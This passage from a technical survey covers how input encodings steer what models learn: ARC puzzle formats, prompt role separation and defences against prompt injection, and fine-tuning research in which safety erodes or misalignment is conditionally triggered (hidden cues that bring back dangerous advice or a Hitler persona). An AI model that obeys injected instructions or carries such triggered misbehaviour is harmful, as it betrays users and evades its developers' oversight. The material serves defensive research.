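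Some of these shortcuts did not come from the digits. Some rules used only a cell's immediate neighbours, where the designers had intended rules about whole objects. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom one by how sparsely it filled its bounding box. Beger and colleagues give examples of these types but don't count them, so 27% is an upper limit on the share of correct answers that depended on colour codes, and the true share is probably well below that.

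The classification also required judgement. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed 85% of the time on average. The model may not have used its stated rule to reach its answer, although the rule and the answer grid matched in more than 90% of the cases examined.

A larger problem with the human comparison is that people saw colours rather than digits. They might also have sorted shapes by their digit codes if they had received the same text as the models. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that they are questioning a narrower claim, that high scores on digit grids show humanlike abstraction. Their results do undermine that claim, but they can't show how much of the gap between people and models comes from the encoding and how much from the solver.

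### The same puzzles as images

Presenting the grids as images mainly left models unable to read them reliably, although an image has no colour codes to sort and so might be expected to lead models back to the intended rules. Models misjudged the grid's dimensions, put objects slightly out of place and translated colours into the wrong digits. Beger and colleagues found errors of this kind in about half of o3's image tasks and in 77% of Gemini's, even with Python available.

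Earlier models also did worse with images than with text. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) used the 48 simplest ConceptARC tasks. GPT-4 solved 69% of them as text, while GPT-4V, the version that reads images, solved 25% as pictures. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also reports lower accuracy with images, because models confuse neighboring cells.

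Accuracy understated how well the models understood the image tasks, though it overstated their understanding of the text tasks. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of image tasks but produced the correct grid in 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude.

Images also made unintended rules less common, but only in some settings. The next table shows the share of unintended rules among those from o3 that fitted the demonstrations. The shares are calculated from the percentages that Beger and colleagues report for each setting.

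| o3's setting | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 28% | 13% |
| Medium effort | 34% | 16% |
| Low effort, with Python | 37% | 21% |
| Medium effort, with Python | 33% | 32% |

Images roughly halved the share of unintended rules without Python, but made almost no difference with Python and medium effort. This may be because o3 used image-processing code to turn the picture back into an array of numbers, which would restore the cues that the image had removed. The models also had to write their answers as digits, so colour codes were never completely absent.

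The low shares without Python may be a selection effect. At medium effort, o3 found a fitting rule in only 36% of image tasks, compared with 83% of text tasks, and those image tasks may have been the ones where the intended rule was easiest to see. The paper's own averages for the models over the 16 concepts are also close, at 30% for text and 27% for images. The evidence that images lead to better rules is therefore suggestive at most.

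Land (2026) built a solver for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* reports that slightly distorted pictures worked better than pixel-perfect ones in early experiments, which fits the first explanation. Land suggests that models treated a perfect picture as another list of cell values and reasoned about it number by number, but gives no figures to support this guess.

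Land compared nine text formats, including comma-separated values, Python lists, symbols and coordinates, and found that a poor choice lowered performance by about 10%. Comma-separated values did best. Coordinates and binary masks did much worse, although binary masks had made Atari agents more robust. Land attributes the poor results to language models' difficulty in producing such compact formats.

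Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, tested what models could see in a grid before trying to solve it. They gave models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, five puzzle grids in four text formats and five image sizes, and asked for descriptions. The models gave positions more precisely from text and described shapes better from images. In one puzzle, the model located all five isolated cells correctly when spaces separated the digits, but placed one of them a column too far to the right when the digits ran together. The model carried out instructions more accurately when given both text and an image. The study used only five puzzles, so it illustrates these effects more than it measures them.

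### Replacing the digits with symbols

In a revised version of their paper, Beger and colleagues added a more direct test of the digits. They replaced each one with a symbol (0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark, 2 an ampersand and so on) and left the puzzles and the rest of the prompt unchanged. They then gave both versions to GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, using the public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 (the current name for the original ARC) and ARC-AGI-2. They ran each version twice:

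| | Digits, run 1 | Digits, run 2 | Symbols, run 1 | Symbols, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% | 80.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% | 23.5% | 16.8% | 13.5% |

Replacing digits with symbols lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by an average of 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2, where the drop was about a third of its score. The two runs of each version differed by at most four points, so the drop is probably real. Beger and colleagues describe the test as preliminary and conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits and may have learned shortcuts based on numbers.

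Separate evidence suggests that these puzzles were in models' training data. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed in *ARC Prize 2025* that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or any colours. The model had learned ARC's colour palette well enough to recognise it from the layout of the numbers. The researchers can't tell how much this knowledge improves the model's scores.

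The symbol test can't distinguish overfitting to digits from using numerical shortcuts, though. A model trained on thousands of digit grids might be better at reading them, and it might also remember some of the public puzzles in their usual form. The symbols could also cause difficulties, since many have special meanings in code and a tokenizer may group them differently from digits.

The direction of a change in score also doesn't show whether a model has lost a shortcut, because losing one lowers the score only if the model fails to find the intended rule instead. On ConceptARC, the intended rules led to correct answers far more often than the unintended ones, so a model that could no longer sort by colour code might even have improved.

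Shuffling which colour each digit stands for would be a cleaner test, because it keeps the familiar characters. Some ARC solvers, such as the one in *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (2026), already do this in training. Once the digits are translated back into colours, a model that follows positions or shapes should give the same answer under every assignment, while one that sorts by digit will often change its answer.

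### A cue for one puzzle or a goal from training

The maze agents that preferred red or green learned that preference in training, and it persisted across 1,000 new mazes. When Gemini sorted shapes by colour code, it chose that rule from a few demonstrations in its prompt. Its weights didn't change, and it kept no record of the rule for the next task. It was presumably trying to produce the correct grid throughout, so the colour code is better described as a cue it used than as a proxy goal.

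Beger and colleagues gave each model the same 48 test grids three times, as text and without Python. The three rules a model gave for a grid all fell into the same class for only 54% to 56% of grids, depending on the model, but the overall share of each class stayed stable from run to run. Training had apparently given the models a steady tendency to come up with unintended rules without determining which puzzles they would use them on.

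The encoding could also have affected that tendency. A model that trains on many puzzles in digit form, and is rewarded for correct grids whatever rule produced them, might learn to look for numerical patterns first. That would be closer to the effect of the extra dish channels on the mouse. None of these studies trained models on different encodings to test this, and Beger and colleagues did not repeat their rule analysis on newer models, which are much better at solving the puzzles. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report that the best scores in February 2026 were over 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

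### Observation formats in ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the benchmark is more relevant to goals, because the solver must work out what it has to achieve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes small games without instructions. At each turn, the player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and chooses an action. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

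*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, November 2026) compared four ways of presenting the first level of one game to Gemini 3.1 Pro. People need about ten actions to complete the level.

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| The grid as 4,096 numbers | 200–300, level not completed |
| An image | 12–24 |
| An image and a description of the scene | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

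Banwait concludes that perception matters more than planning in these games. The difference between numbers and an image is large, and it is the opposite of what Beger and colleagues found on ConceptARC. But Banwait ran only one trial per format, on one level, and yet reports two of the counts as ranges. The last two rows also differ in more than the encoding, because the description interprets the scene and code gives the model a new ability.

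The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, arguing that neither perception nor the input format holds models back. It cites a game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness (software that other researchers had built around the model). A harness can reorganise the model's input, so this doesn't fully rule out perception. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* provides a better argument. It reports that models receive only a text version of each frame, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% for a later model with similar settings. Text observations may slow some models down, but they don't prevent a strong model from playing well if it can remember what it has worked out.

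Banwait's other experiments show how an encoding could give an agent the wrong goal during play. One version of the system guessed objects' roles, such as player or target, from a single frame and added them to the observation as labels. Geometric facts, such as which areas were enclosed, were always correct on 23 games that Banwait had not used to develop the system, but the guessed roles were correct only 6% to 50% of the time. An agent that treats such a label as fact may take many actions pursuing an object that does nothing. Banwait's remedy is to present each role as a guess, along with one action that would test it.

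## Marking who is speaking in a language model's prompt

Chat products also attach role labels to a model's input, but they label passages of text rather than objects in a game. The system role holds the developer's instructions, the user role holds the user's message, and the tool role holds outside material such as web pages. Software joins these passages into one sequence of tokens before the model receives them. In Llama 3's format, the sequence starts with a special marker, and each passage starts with a header naming its role and ends with an end-of-turn marker.

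A word such as "translate" has the same vector whether the developer wrote it or it came from a web page. The model has to work out the author from markers elsewhere in the sequence and from the position IDs, which record where each token is. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that few tokens carry role information, so the signal is likely to weaken in long prompts.

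Roles determine whose goal the model should pursue. If the system text asks for the verbs in a passage and the user text is "Repeat: Access granted", the model should pick out the verbs, not repeat the phrase. In prompt injection, attackers exploit confusion about roles by placing instructions in text that the model is only supposed to process.

### Two proxies for a role

Developers often train models to resist prompt injection using examples in which the hostile instruction is always in the user text. A model can fit these examples by learning to treat user text as data, or by learning to ignore anything that looks like an attack. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took a version of GPT-3.5 trained this way and added a sentence to its prompt telling it to ignore its constraints. The model refused the user's request 99.8% of the time when the sentence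 was in the user text and 99.2% when it was in the system text. Before the training, those rates were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to roles.

Wang and colleagues built a training set of about 2,300 harmless examples to rule out hostile wording as a cue. The system text set one of 50 tasks, and the user text could be read either as data for that task or as a separate request. One task was to predict whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. When the user text was "What if humans could live forever?", the correct output was "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality. The intended rule was to treat all system text as instruction and all user text as data.

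They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples and tested it as a password checker against four sets of hostile user texts, three meant to make the model reveal its instructions and one meant to make it grant access. The original model resisted at most 10% of the attacks in any set. The fine-tuned model resisted between 33% and 90%, so it seemed to have learned something about roles.

The model's mistakes suggested that it was not following roles. In one case it obeyed a request in the user text to check some grammar, a kind of task that the system text had assigned in training. Wang and colleagues therefore swapped the contents of the system and user roles in examples held back from training. This would have changed the answers of a model that followed roles, but the model's answers stayed largely the same. It had been using the type of task as a proxy for the role.

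Adding swapped examples to the training set made that proxy unreliable, much as distinguishing levels do for a game agent. The model then resisted 72% to 96% of the attacks in each set, but it had learned another proxy. Developers often start the system text with general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", and put the main task after them. When Wang and colleagues did this, the model often ignored the main task and obeyed the user text. The remarks did much less harm when they came after the task.

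The meaning of the remarks might have caused this, so Wang and colleagues also tried two changes that added no meaning. In one test they inserted "empty" tokens, such as line breaks, before the task. In another they raised the task's position IDs without adding any tokens. Both changes made the model gradually stop treating the task as an instruction, because it had learned to give authority to whatever text was closest to the start of the prompt.

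Raising the position IDs changed whose instructions the model followed without changing the words or their order, so the encoding alone caused the difference. Closeness to the start explains this better than an unfamiliar jump in numbering does, because the empty tokens had a similar effect without creating a jump.

Wang and colleagues suggest that, during their original training, models learn to pick out the first few tokens but see little text with role markers. If so, models can use a token's closeness to the start more readily than the markers, even though the markers indicate the role perfectly.

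### A gap in the position IDs

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to leave a gap of $d$ unused position IDs between the system text and the user text. If the last system token has ID $k$, the first user token gets $k + 1 + d$ instead of $k + 1$. Here is a short prompt with $d = 256$:

| Part of the prompt | Usual position IDs | With the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0 | 0 |
| System header | 1–3 | 1–3 |
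| "Extract verbs from input" | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| End-of-turn marker | 8 | 8 |
| User header | 9–11 | 265–267 |
| "Translate" | 12 | 268 |

Llama models use position IDs to measure how far apart two tokens are. The gap increases the distance from "input" to "Translate" from 5 to 261 but leaves the distance from "Extract" to "input" at 3. Each passage therefore keeps its internal order, and every user token is far from every system token. As long as both passages are shorter than $d$ tokens, any two tokens more than $d$ apart have different roles. This isn't always true for longer passages, so a gap of 256 might help less with a long web page.

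Wang and colleagues trained models with the gap on the original examples, without the swapped ones, choosing $d = 512$ for Llama and $d = 256$ for Gemma, a Google model, by their performance on validation data. They compared these models with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that also trained the vectors of the header markers, to make the markers a stronger signal. The table shows the share of attacks resisted:

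| Model and test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Stronger markers | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, revealing instructions (Gandalf Summarization) | 90% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama, revealing instructions (Gandalf Ignore) | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| Llama, revealing instructions (TensorTrust) | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama, granting access (TensorTrust) | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma, revealing instructions (Gandalf Summarization) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
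| Gemma, revealing instructions (Gandalf Ignore) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, revealing instructions (TensorTrust) | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma, granting access (TensorTrust) | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap clearly helped against the TensorTrust attempts to make the model reveal its instructions. Llama's 4-point gain against attempts to make it grant access is small enough to be chance, and so is its decline on Gandalf Summarization, which has only 114 prompts. Stronger markers changed the scores by −1 to 5 points.

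For Llama, changing the data did more than changing the encoding. Adding swapped examples raised its resistance from 33% to 72% on attempts to make it grant access and from 33% to 96% on the TensorTrust attempts to make it reveal instructions. But writing those examples required first discovering the task-type proxy, whereas the gap can be used without knowing which proxy a model will learn.

The gap also helped with the proxy that remained after training on the swapped examples. When Wang and colleagues put general remarks before the task, models trained with both the swapped examples and the gap resisted more attacks than models trained without the gap, and more than models trained on extra examples that contained such remarks. The gap lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks only slightly, from 98% to 96% or 97%.

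No later study appears to have repeated the position-gap experiment, but there is independent evidence that models identify roles by position. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, placed identical passages of web text inside the markers for five roles and trained a linear classifier to identify the role from a model's internal activity. Because only the markers differed between roles, the classifier could learn only their effect. On other text, the probability it gave to the system role fell steadily with distance from the start, and inserting system markers made no difference.

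Style had a similar influence. Ye and colleagues relabelled users' messages as tool output in four models with 20 to 120 billion weights. The classifier still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role at most 20%. In 1,000 tests with hostile instructions on web pages, the model obeyed 2% of the instructions that the classifier rated least like user text and 70% of those it rated most like user text.

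Ye and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the boundary set by the markers doesn't exist inside the model, because a classifier trained on neutral web text may miss other ways a model represents roles. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues trained a classifier on prompts chosen to be difficult, and it could reliably separate instructions from data in ordinary models after several layers. Models may therefore represent the role but give it less weight than style and position.

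### Putting the role into every token

Instead of relying on a few markers, Wu and colleagues add a learned role vector to every token's vector:

$$e_m = e^{\text{token}}_m + e^{\text{role}}_{h_m},$$

where $h_m$ is the role of token $m$: system, user, data or the model's own output. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, this takes only 16,384 extra weights.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B with role vectors and compared it with versions that marked roles by ordinary words or by new marker tokens. The table shows the average share of attacks resisted when the hostile text was in places that the training data had not covered:

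| Training data | Ordinary words | New marker tokens | Role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples | 47.1% | 50.7% | 61.1% |
| Harmless and hostile examples | 80.5% | 82.9% | 90.3% |

New markers again had little effect. Role vectors helped more, though less than adding hostile examples to the training data.

ASIDE, a method by Zverev and colleagues, instead rotates the vectors of data tokens. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(-x_2, x_1)$. For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The dot product of the original and rotated vectors is zero, so each token's data version is at right angles to its instruction version.

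Rotating every input would make no difference to a rotationally invariant learner, but ASIDE rotates only the data. This preserves the dot products between inputs with the same role and changes those between inputs with different roles. With this rotation, learning to obey a word in an instruction would have no direct effect on a linear model's response to the same word in data. Adding a small role vector instead would leave the two versions of the word almost identical at the start of training.

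Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion weights on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and no attacks. They then inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instructions or the data, and scored each model on whether it carried out the inserted instruction only when it was in the instructions. ASIDE raised this score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points over models that used special markers and an explanation of which text was which. When the researchers gave the inserted text instruction vectors instead of data vectors, the model carried it out almost twice as often, so the encoding itself was protecting the model.

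In the same tests, role vectors gave no consistent improvement. With role vectors, a classifier could identify the role perfectly from the model's first layer, but from later layers it did only about as well as with markers alone. With ASIDE, the role stayed easier to identify throughout.

The two papers also report different results for Llama-2-13B. Wu and colleagues found that role vectors made the model resist about 16 percentage points more of the attacks that placed hostile text at the end of the data. Zverev and colleagues used tests based on the same benchmark and found almost no change. The two groups trained on different versions of the data, and Zverev and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each method. Either difference could matter, but nobody has isolated the cause.

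ASIDE isn't always better, either. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) notes that role vectors did better than ASIDE for Qwen3 when the attack came directly from the user. *Heads of Security* (2026) applied ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that this made the model worse at using tools. In one test, the model wrote that it was fetching a to-do list but never called the tool.

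Other researchers have extended role vectors. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds them at every layer so that the signal is less likely to fade, which requires about 400,000 extra weights in Llama-3.1-8B. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines them with new markers to distinguish five levels of authority.

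### Behaviour tied to a prompt template

A prompt template is the fixed text and markers that software puts around each request. Fine-tuning usually uses one template throughout, so the data doesn't determine whether the model should behave in the new way everywhere or only when it sees that template.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, studied this in Llama 2-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, which can weaken such training even though the problems are harmless. One comparison changed only the format. The training template had an introductory text but no chat markers, and the test used the same words with and without the markers:

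| | Without chat markers | With chat markers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests obeyed before fine-tuning | 16.3% | 4.8% |
| Harmful requests obeyed after fine-tuning | 57.5% | 11.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved before fine-tuning | 9.1% | 20.6% |
| Mathematics problems solved after fine-tuning | 34.0% | 32.2% |

The increase in harmful compliance appeared mostly in the format used in training, while the model solved mathematics problems about equally well in both formats. Removing the introductory words from the prompts of a model fine-tuned with both the words and the markers reduced the share of problems it solved from 33.1% to 15.6%, and its compliance with harmful requests from 46.4% to 8.1%. The loss of safety therefore depended on both the markers and the words, while the mathematical skill depended mainly on the words.

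Lyu and colleagues also tested a template with a safety instruction, which changes the prompt's content as well as its format. The model obeyed 18.1% of harmful requests when they used this template in both fine-tuning and testing, but 1.1% when they fine-tuned with chat markers alone and added the safety instruction only for the test. They recommend the second arrangement, although it lowered the mathematics score from 33.5% to 30.0%. Fine-tuning with the safety instruction may have taught the model to treat it as a routine part of prompts that it should always answer.

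### Bad behaviour behind a trigger

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in those experiments rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

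Dubiński and colleagues then tested common ways of preventing the problem. Each one nearly eliminated bad answers to the standard test questions, but some returned when the prompt contained a cue from the training data:

| Training | Cue added to the test | Standard questions | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
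| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | A request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | A request to answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The trigger depended on what distinguished the bad examples from the good ones. The recipes all had the same format and only the subject distinguished the poisonous ones, so the subject became the trigger. The insecure code differed from ordinary chat in both format and subject, and a code-like template was enough to trigger the bad behavior. In both cases, a model that behaved badly everywhere would have fitted the harmless examples poorly, so mixing them in made the cue more useful for fitting the data.

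The effect remaining after 10,000 ordinary chats was very small, so that intervention is better described as mostly successful. The mixtures are more worrying, because even a set with 90% insecure code produced almost no bad answers to GPT-4o's standard questions.

Another intervention, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour appropriate, in the hope that the model won't behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to training data that normally leads GPT-4.1 to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona when a prompt asks for a particular answer format. When tested without the instruction, most of the inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the instruction was included in the test prompt, the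 inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly every time.

Instructions with similar wording could also trigger the persona, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. The models were apparently responding to the form of the sentence rather than its meaning. The effect varied widely between random seeds. With a different inoculation instruction, only close copies of that instruction triggered the persona.

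These triggers are less purely a matter of format than the chat markers that Lyu and colleagues changed, because a request for a Python string adds words that suggest programming. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) instead changed the format of the training data and kept its meaning the same. Examples written as requests for advice, as the test questions were, caused significantly more misalignment than examples written as functions to complete.

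Commercial models also learn accidental links of this kind. Developers assemble training data from separate collections, each with its own purpose and style, and a model can learn to associate a collection's style with the behaviour it teaches. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found such effects in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, including cases where a model rejected true facts because of the format of the question. They built one tool that searches for unexpected behaviour and another that traces it back to particular training data. Such tools are useful because a developer who doesn't know about the bad examples is unlikely to guess what triggers the resulting behaviour, as Dubiński and colleagues point out.

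## Choosing an encoding to favour the intended goal

A designer who suspects that a model will learn the wrong cue can change the encoding in four ways:

- Remove the proxy cue, for example by deleting the opponent from the list of objects in Pong.
- Weaken it by lowering its scale or the number of channels that carry it, for example by using one dish channel instead of six.
- Strengthen the intended cue by enlarging it, repeating it or giving it a channel of its own.
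- Vary the proxy cue at random during training so that it stops indicating the right answer, as SimCLR does with colour.

In the linear model of two cues, a proxy cue at scale 2 gets 80% of the influence when the intended cue is at scale 1. Either cutting the proxy's scale to ½ or raising the intended cue's scale to 4 lowers the proxy's share to 20%. The proxy keeps some influence in both cases because the training data still doesn't separate the cues.

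Random variation in the encoding can separate the intended goal from the proxy. If the encoding multiplies the proxy cue by a new random number for each example, any rule that relies on the proxy makes errors, so the only rule that fits every example ignores it. But training may take a long time to find that rule. If both cues have a scale of 1 and the random number lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the model quickly learns roughly equal weights on the two cues, then moves towards the correct rule about 50 times more slowly. If the random number is equally likely to be positive or negative, then from the start the proxy gains no weight on average.

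### Random colours and textures

The simplest random variation for images is to shuffle the red, green and blue channels. A random convolution goes further and replaces each pixel's colour with random weighted sums of the channels, using new weights throughout training. With a filter one pixel wide, this recolours the image:

$$\begin{pmatrix} r' \\ g' \\ b' \end{pmatrix} = M \begin{pmatrix} r \\ g \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

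where $M$ is a random 3×3 matrix. Shuffling is the special case in which each row and column of $M$ contains a single 1 and two 0s. Wider filters also mix neighbouring pixels, which scrambles fine texture but leaves large shapes recognisable. If the filter is too wide, it can distort the content of the image as well, as *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) points out.

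*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared random convolutions with milder changes. In one experiment, a classifier learned from photographs of bright dogs and dark cats and then had to classify dark dogs and bright cats. In another, agents trained on a single CoinRun level and then played it with new backgrounds.

| Change to the training images | Dogs and cats, brightness reversed | CoinRun, new backgrounds |
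|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 34.6% |
| Greyscale | 70.9% | 26.9% |
| Colour jitter | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| Random convolution | 84.4% | 76.7% |

The ordinary classifier's accuracy on the cue-conflict photographs was 40.3%, which is below chance, so it often relied on brightness instead of the animal. Colour jitter, which multiplies brightness, contrast and saturation by random numbers between 0.5 and 1.5, barely helped, as expected from the linear model. Converting the images to greyscale helped a lot even though it preserves brightness, perhaps because the classifier had also used hue.

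The CoinRun figures are weaker evidence about goals because the coin stayed in its usual place. An agent that had learned only to go right could therefore score as well as one that had learned to pursue the coin.

*Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet, using random filters up to seven pixels wide to alter the images. Randomising half of the training images raised the network's shape bias from 25.4% to 48.2% and its accuracy on sketches from 10.3% to 18.1%. Blending every image with a randomised version of itself raised shape bias to 54.9%, but sketch accuracy only to 16.9%. This fits the argument in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) that more shape bias doesn't clearly cause more robustness.

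### Permuting ARC's colour codes

For ARC puzzles, randomly changing which digit stands for which colour is the equivalent of shuffling channels. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common procedure, which turns each puzzle into 1,000 versions by combining random recolourings with rotations and reflections. At test time, software translates the model's answer back into the original colours.

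Recolouring makes numerical coincidences unlikely to persist. With four shapes, the rule "remove the two shapes with the lowest codes" has a 1 in 6 chance of matching "remove the top and bottom shapes" for any one colouring, but only a 1 in 7,776 chance of matching it in all five of five independent recolourings.

Recolouring the examples is a useful check for programs that take the shortcut of sorting by colour code, because such a program would usually fail the recoloured examples. Land decided against using this check on candidate programs, reasoning that a program that overfits the original examples will usually pass the recoloured ones too. That is true of a program that has misunderstood the shapes or positions.

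A designer can also make the colours interchangeable without random variation. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) gave each colour its own layer, marked occupied cells with the same learned vector in every layer, and processed all the layers with the same weights. Apart from the effects of a learned component that can adapt to individual puzzles, recolouring the input recolours the output in the same way, so the network can't sort by code.

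Their model scored 45.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with eight rotations and reflections of each puzzle. TRM, a similar model, scored 44.6% with about 1,000 versions of each puzzle. The difference in score is well within the margin of error, but their model used far fewer training examples. The method also helped with Sudoku, where the digits are interchangeable. After training only on 9×9 grids, their model solved 95% of 4×4 puzzles, while TRM solved none.

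### Splitting words at random

Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, vary a tokenizer's output by randomly skipping merges during training. Building *dogs* from single letters takes three merges (o + g, d + og and dog + s). With a 10% chance of skipping each one, the model would see the word in four forms:

| Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|
| dogs | 72.9% |
| dog, s | 8.1% |
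| d, og, s | 9% |
| d, o, g, s | 10% |

During training, the tokenizer sometimes splits words differently, so the model receives *dog* as a separate piece of *dogs* and can connect the two directly. After training, the tokenizer goes back to its usual splits. In translation tests, this method raised scores by up to 2.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tokenizes text as usual, then splits randomly chosen tokens into two smaller tokens each, all from the same vocabulary. A model with 50 million weights trained this way could later learn to answer, almost perfectly, questions such as which of four words contains the most *n*s. The same model trained with ordinary tokenization could not reach high accuracy. The method also works with existing models. GPT-2 improved on such questions after 7,000 more training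 steps with random splits.

In a separate experiment, a model trained on addition problems whose numbers were split at random solved them almost perfectly, even when the numbers were split in ways that did not appear in training. This result is about an ability rather than a goal, but a model that gives the same answer under every split isn't using the split as a cue.

### Predictions for the red line and the yellow gem

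The maze agents that learned to reach a yellow line are a good test case for choosing an encoding. On a black background, they must choose between a red line, which has the intended shape, and a yellow gem. In the toy model of this choice, an object's score is the sum of its weighted colour values, plus a small bonus $s$ if it is a line. The scores below are predictions from that model, not experimental results. They use $s = 0.2$ except in the last row, where the encoding raises the bonus.

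| Encoding | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB, agent using only red | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| RGB, agent using only green | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Greyscale | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Shuffled channels | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Brightest channel only | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| RGB with an added shape channel | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

Converting the inputs to greyscale removes colour but leaves a brightness cue. The standard conversion is $0.299r + 0.587g + 0.114b$, which turns pure yellow into 226 out of 255, green into 150 and red into 76. The red line is therefore a third as bright as the yellow line from training, while the gem matches it exactly. Greyscale should therefore make agents with different seeds behave alike, but they would all go to the gem. Averaging the three channels, as Lee and colleagues did, gives 170 for yellow and 85 for both red and green, so yellow is still twice as bright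 as either.

Shuffling the channels turns the yellow training line into a yellow, magenta or cyan line with equal probability. To score all three alike, the agent has to give every channel the same weight, ½. The agent then no longer chooses arbitrarily between red and green, but the gem still scores higher because a yellow object lights two channels and a red one lights only one. A random convolution would vary this cue as well. In the linear model, no fixed set of colour weights could then give the goal a consistent score, and only a rule based on shape would fit every training image.

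Replacing the three channels with the value of the brightest one gives every pure colour the same value, 255. The shape bonus then determines the agent's choice, so the agent should choose the line. However, the agent could no longer use colour for anything else, such as telling walls from goals.

The last encoding strengthens shape instead of removing colour. It adds a fourth channel with value $k$ wherever there is a line and 0 elsewhere. Gradient descent from zero gives this channel a bonus of $k^2/2$ times the combined influence of red and green. The red line and the gem tie at $k = 1$, and the line wins easily at $k = 2$, where the bonus is 2. Under Adam the bonus is $k/2$, so the tie is also at $k = 1$, but the line's lead at $k = 2$ is smaller. A simulator can fill in this channel because it has the lines' positions. For photographs, the designer would first need a program that recognises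 lines, which may be most of the original problem.

A real network could depart from these predictions, for example by responding to anything that isn't black, regardless of its brightness. Agents trained on a red line also split between a yellow line and a red gem, even though they should have had no tie between channels to resolve. The reason is still unclear.

### A procedure for choosing

The evidence so far suggests the following procedure:

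1. List the cues that predict success in training. Include ones that a person wouldn't notice, such as compression traces, the order of colour codes and distance from the start of a prompt.
2. Measure how easily each cue can be read from the untrained network, as Hermann and Lampinen did. Compare cues at the same layer, because in one of their networks every cue became harder to read in the later layers.
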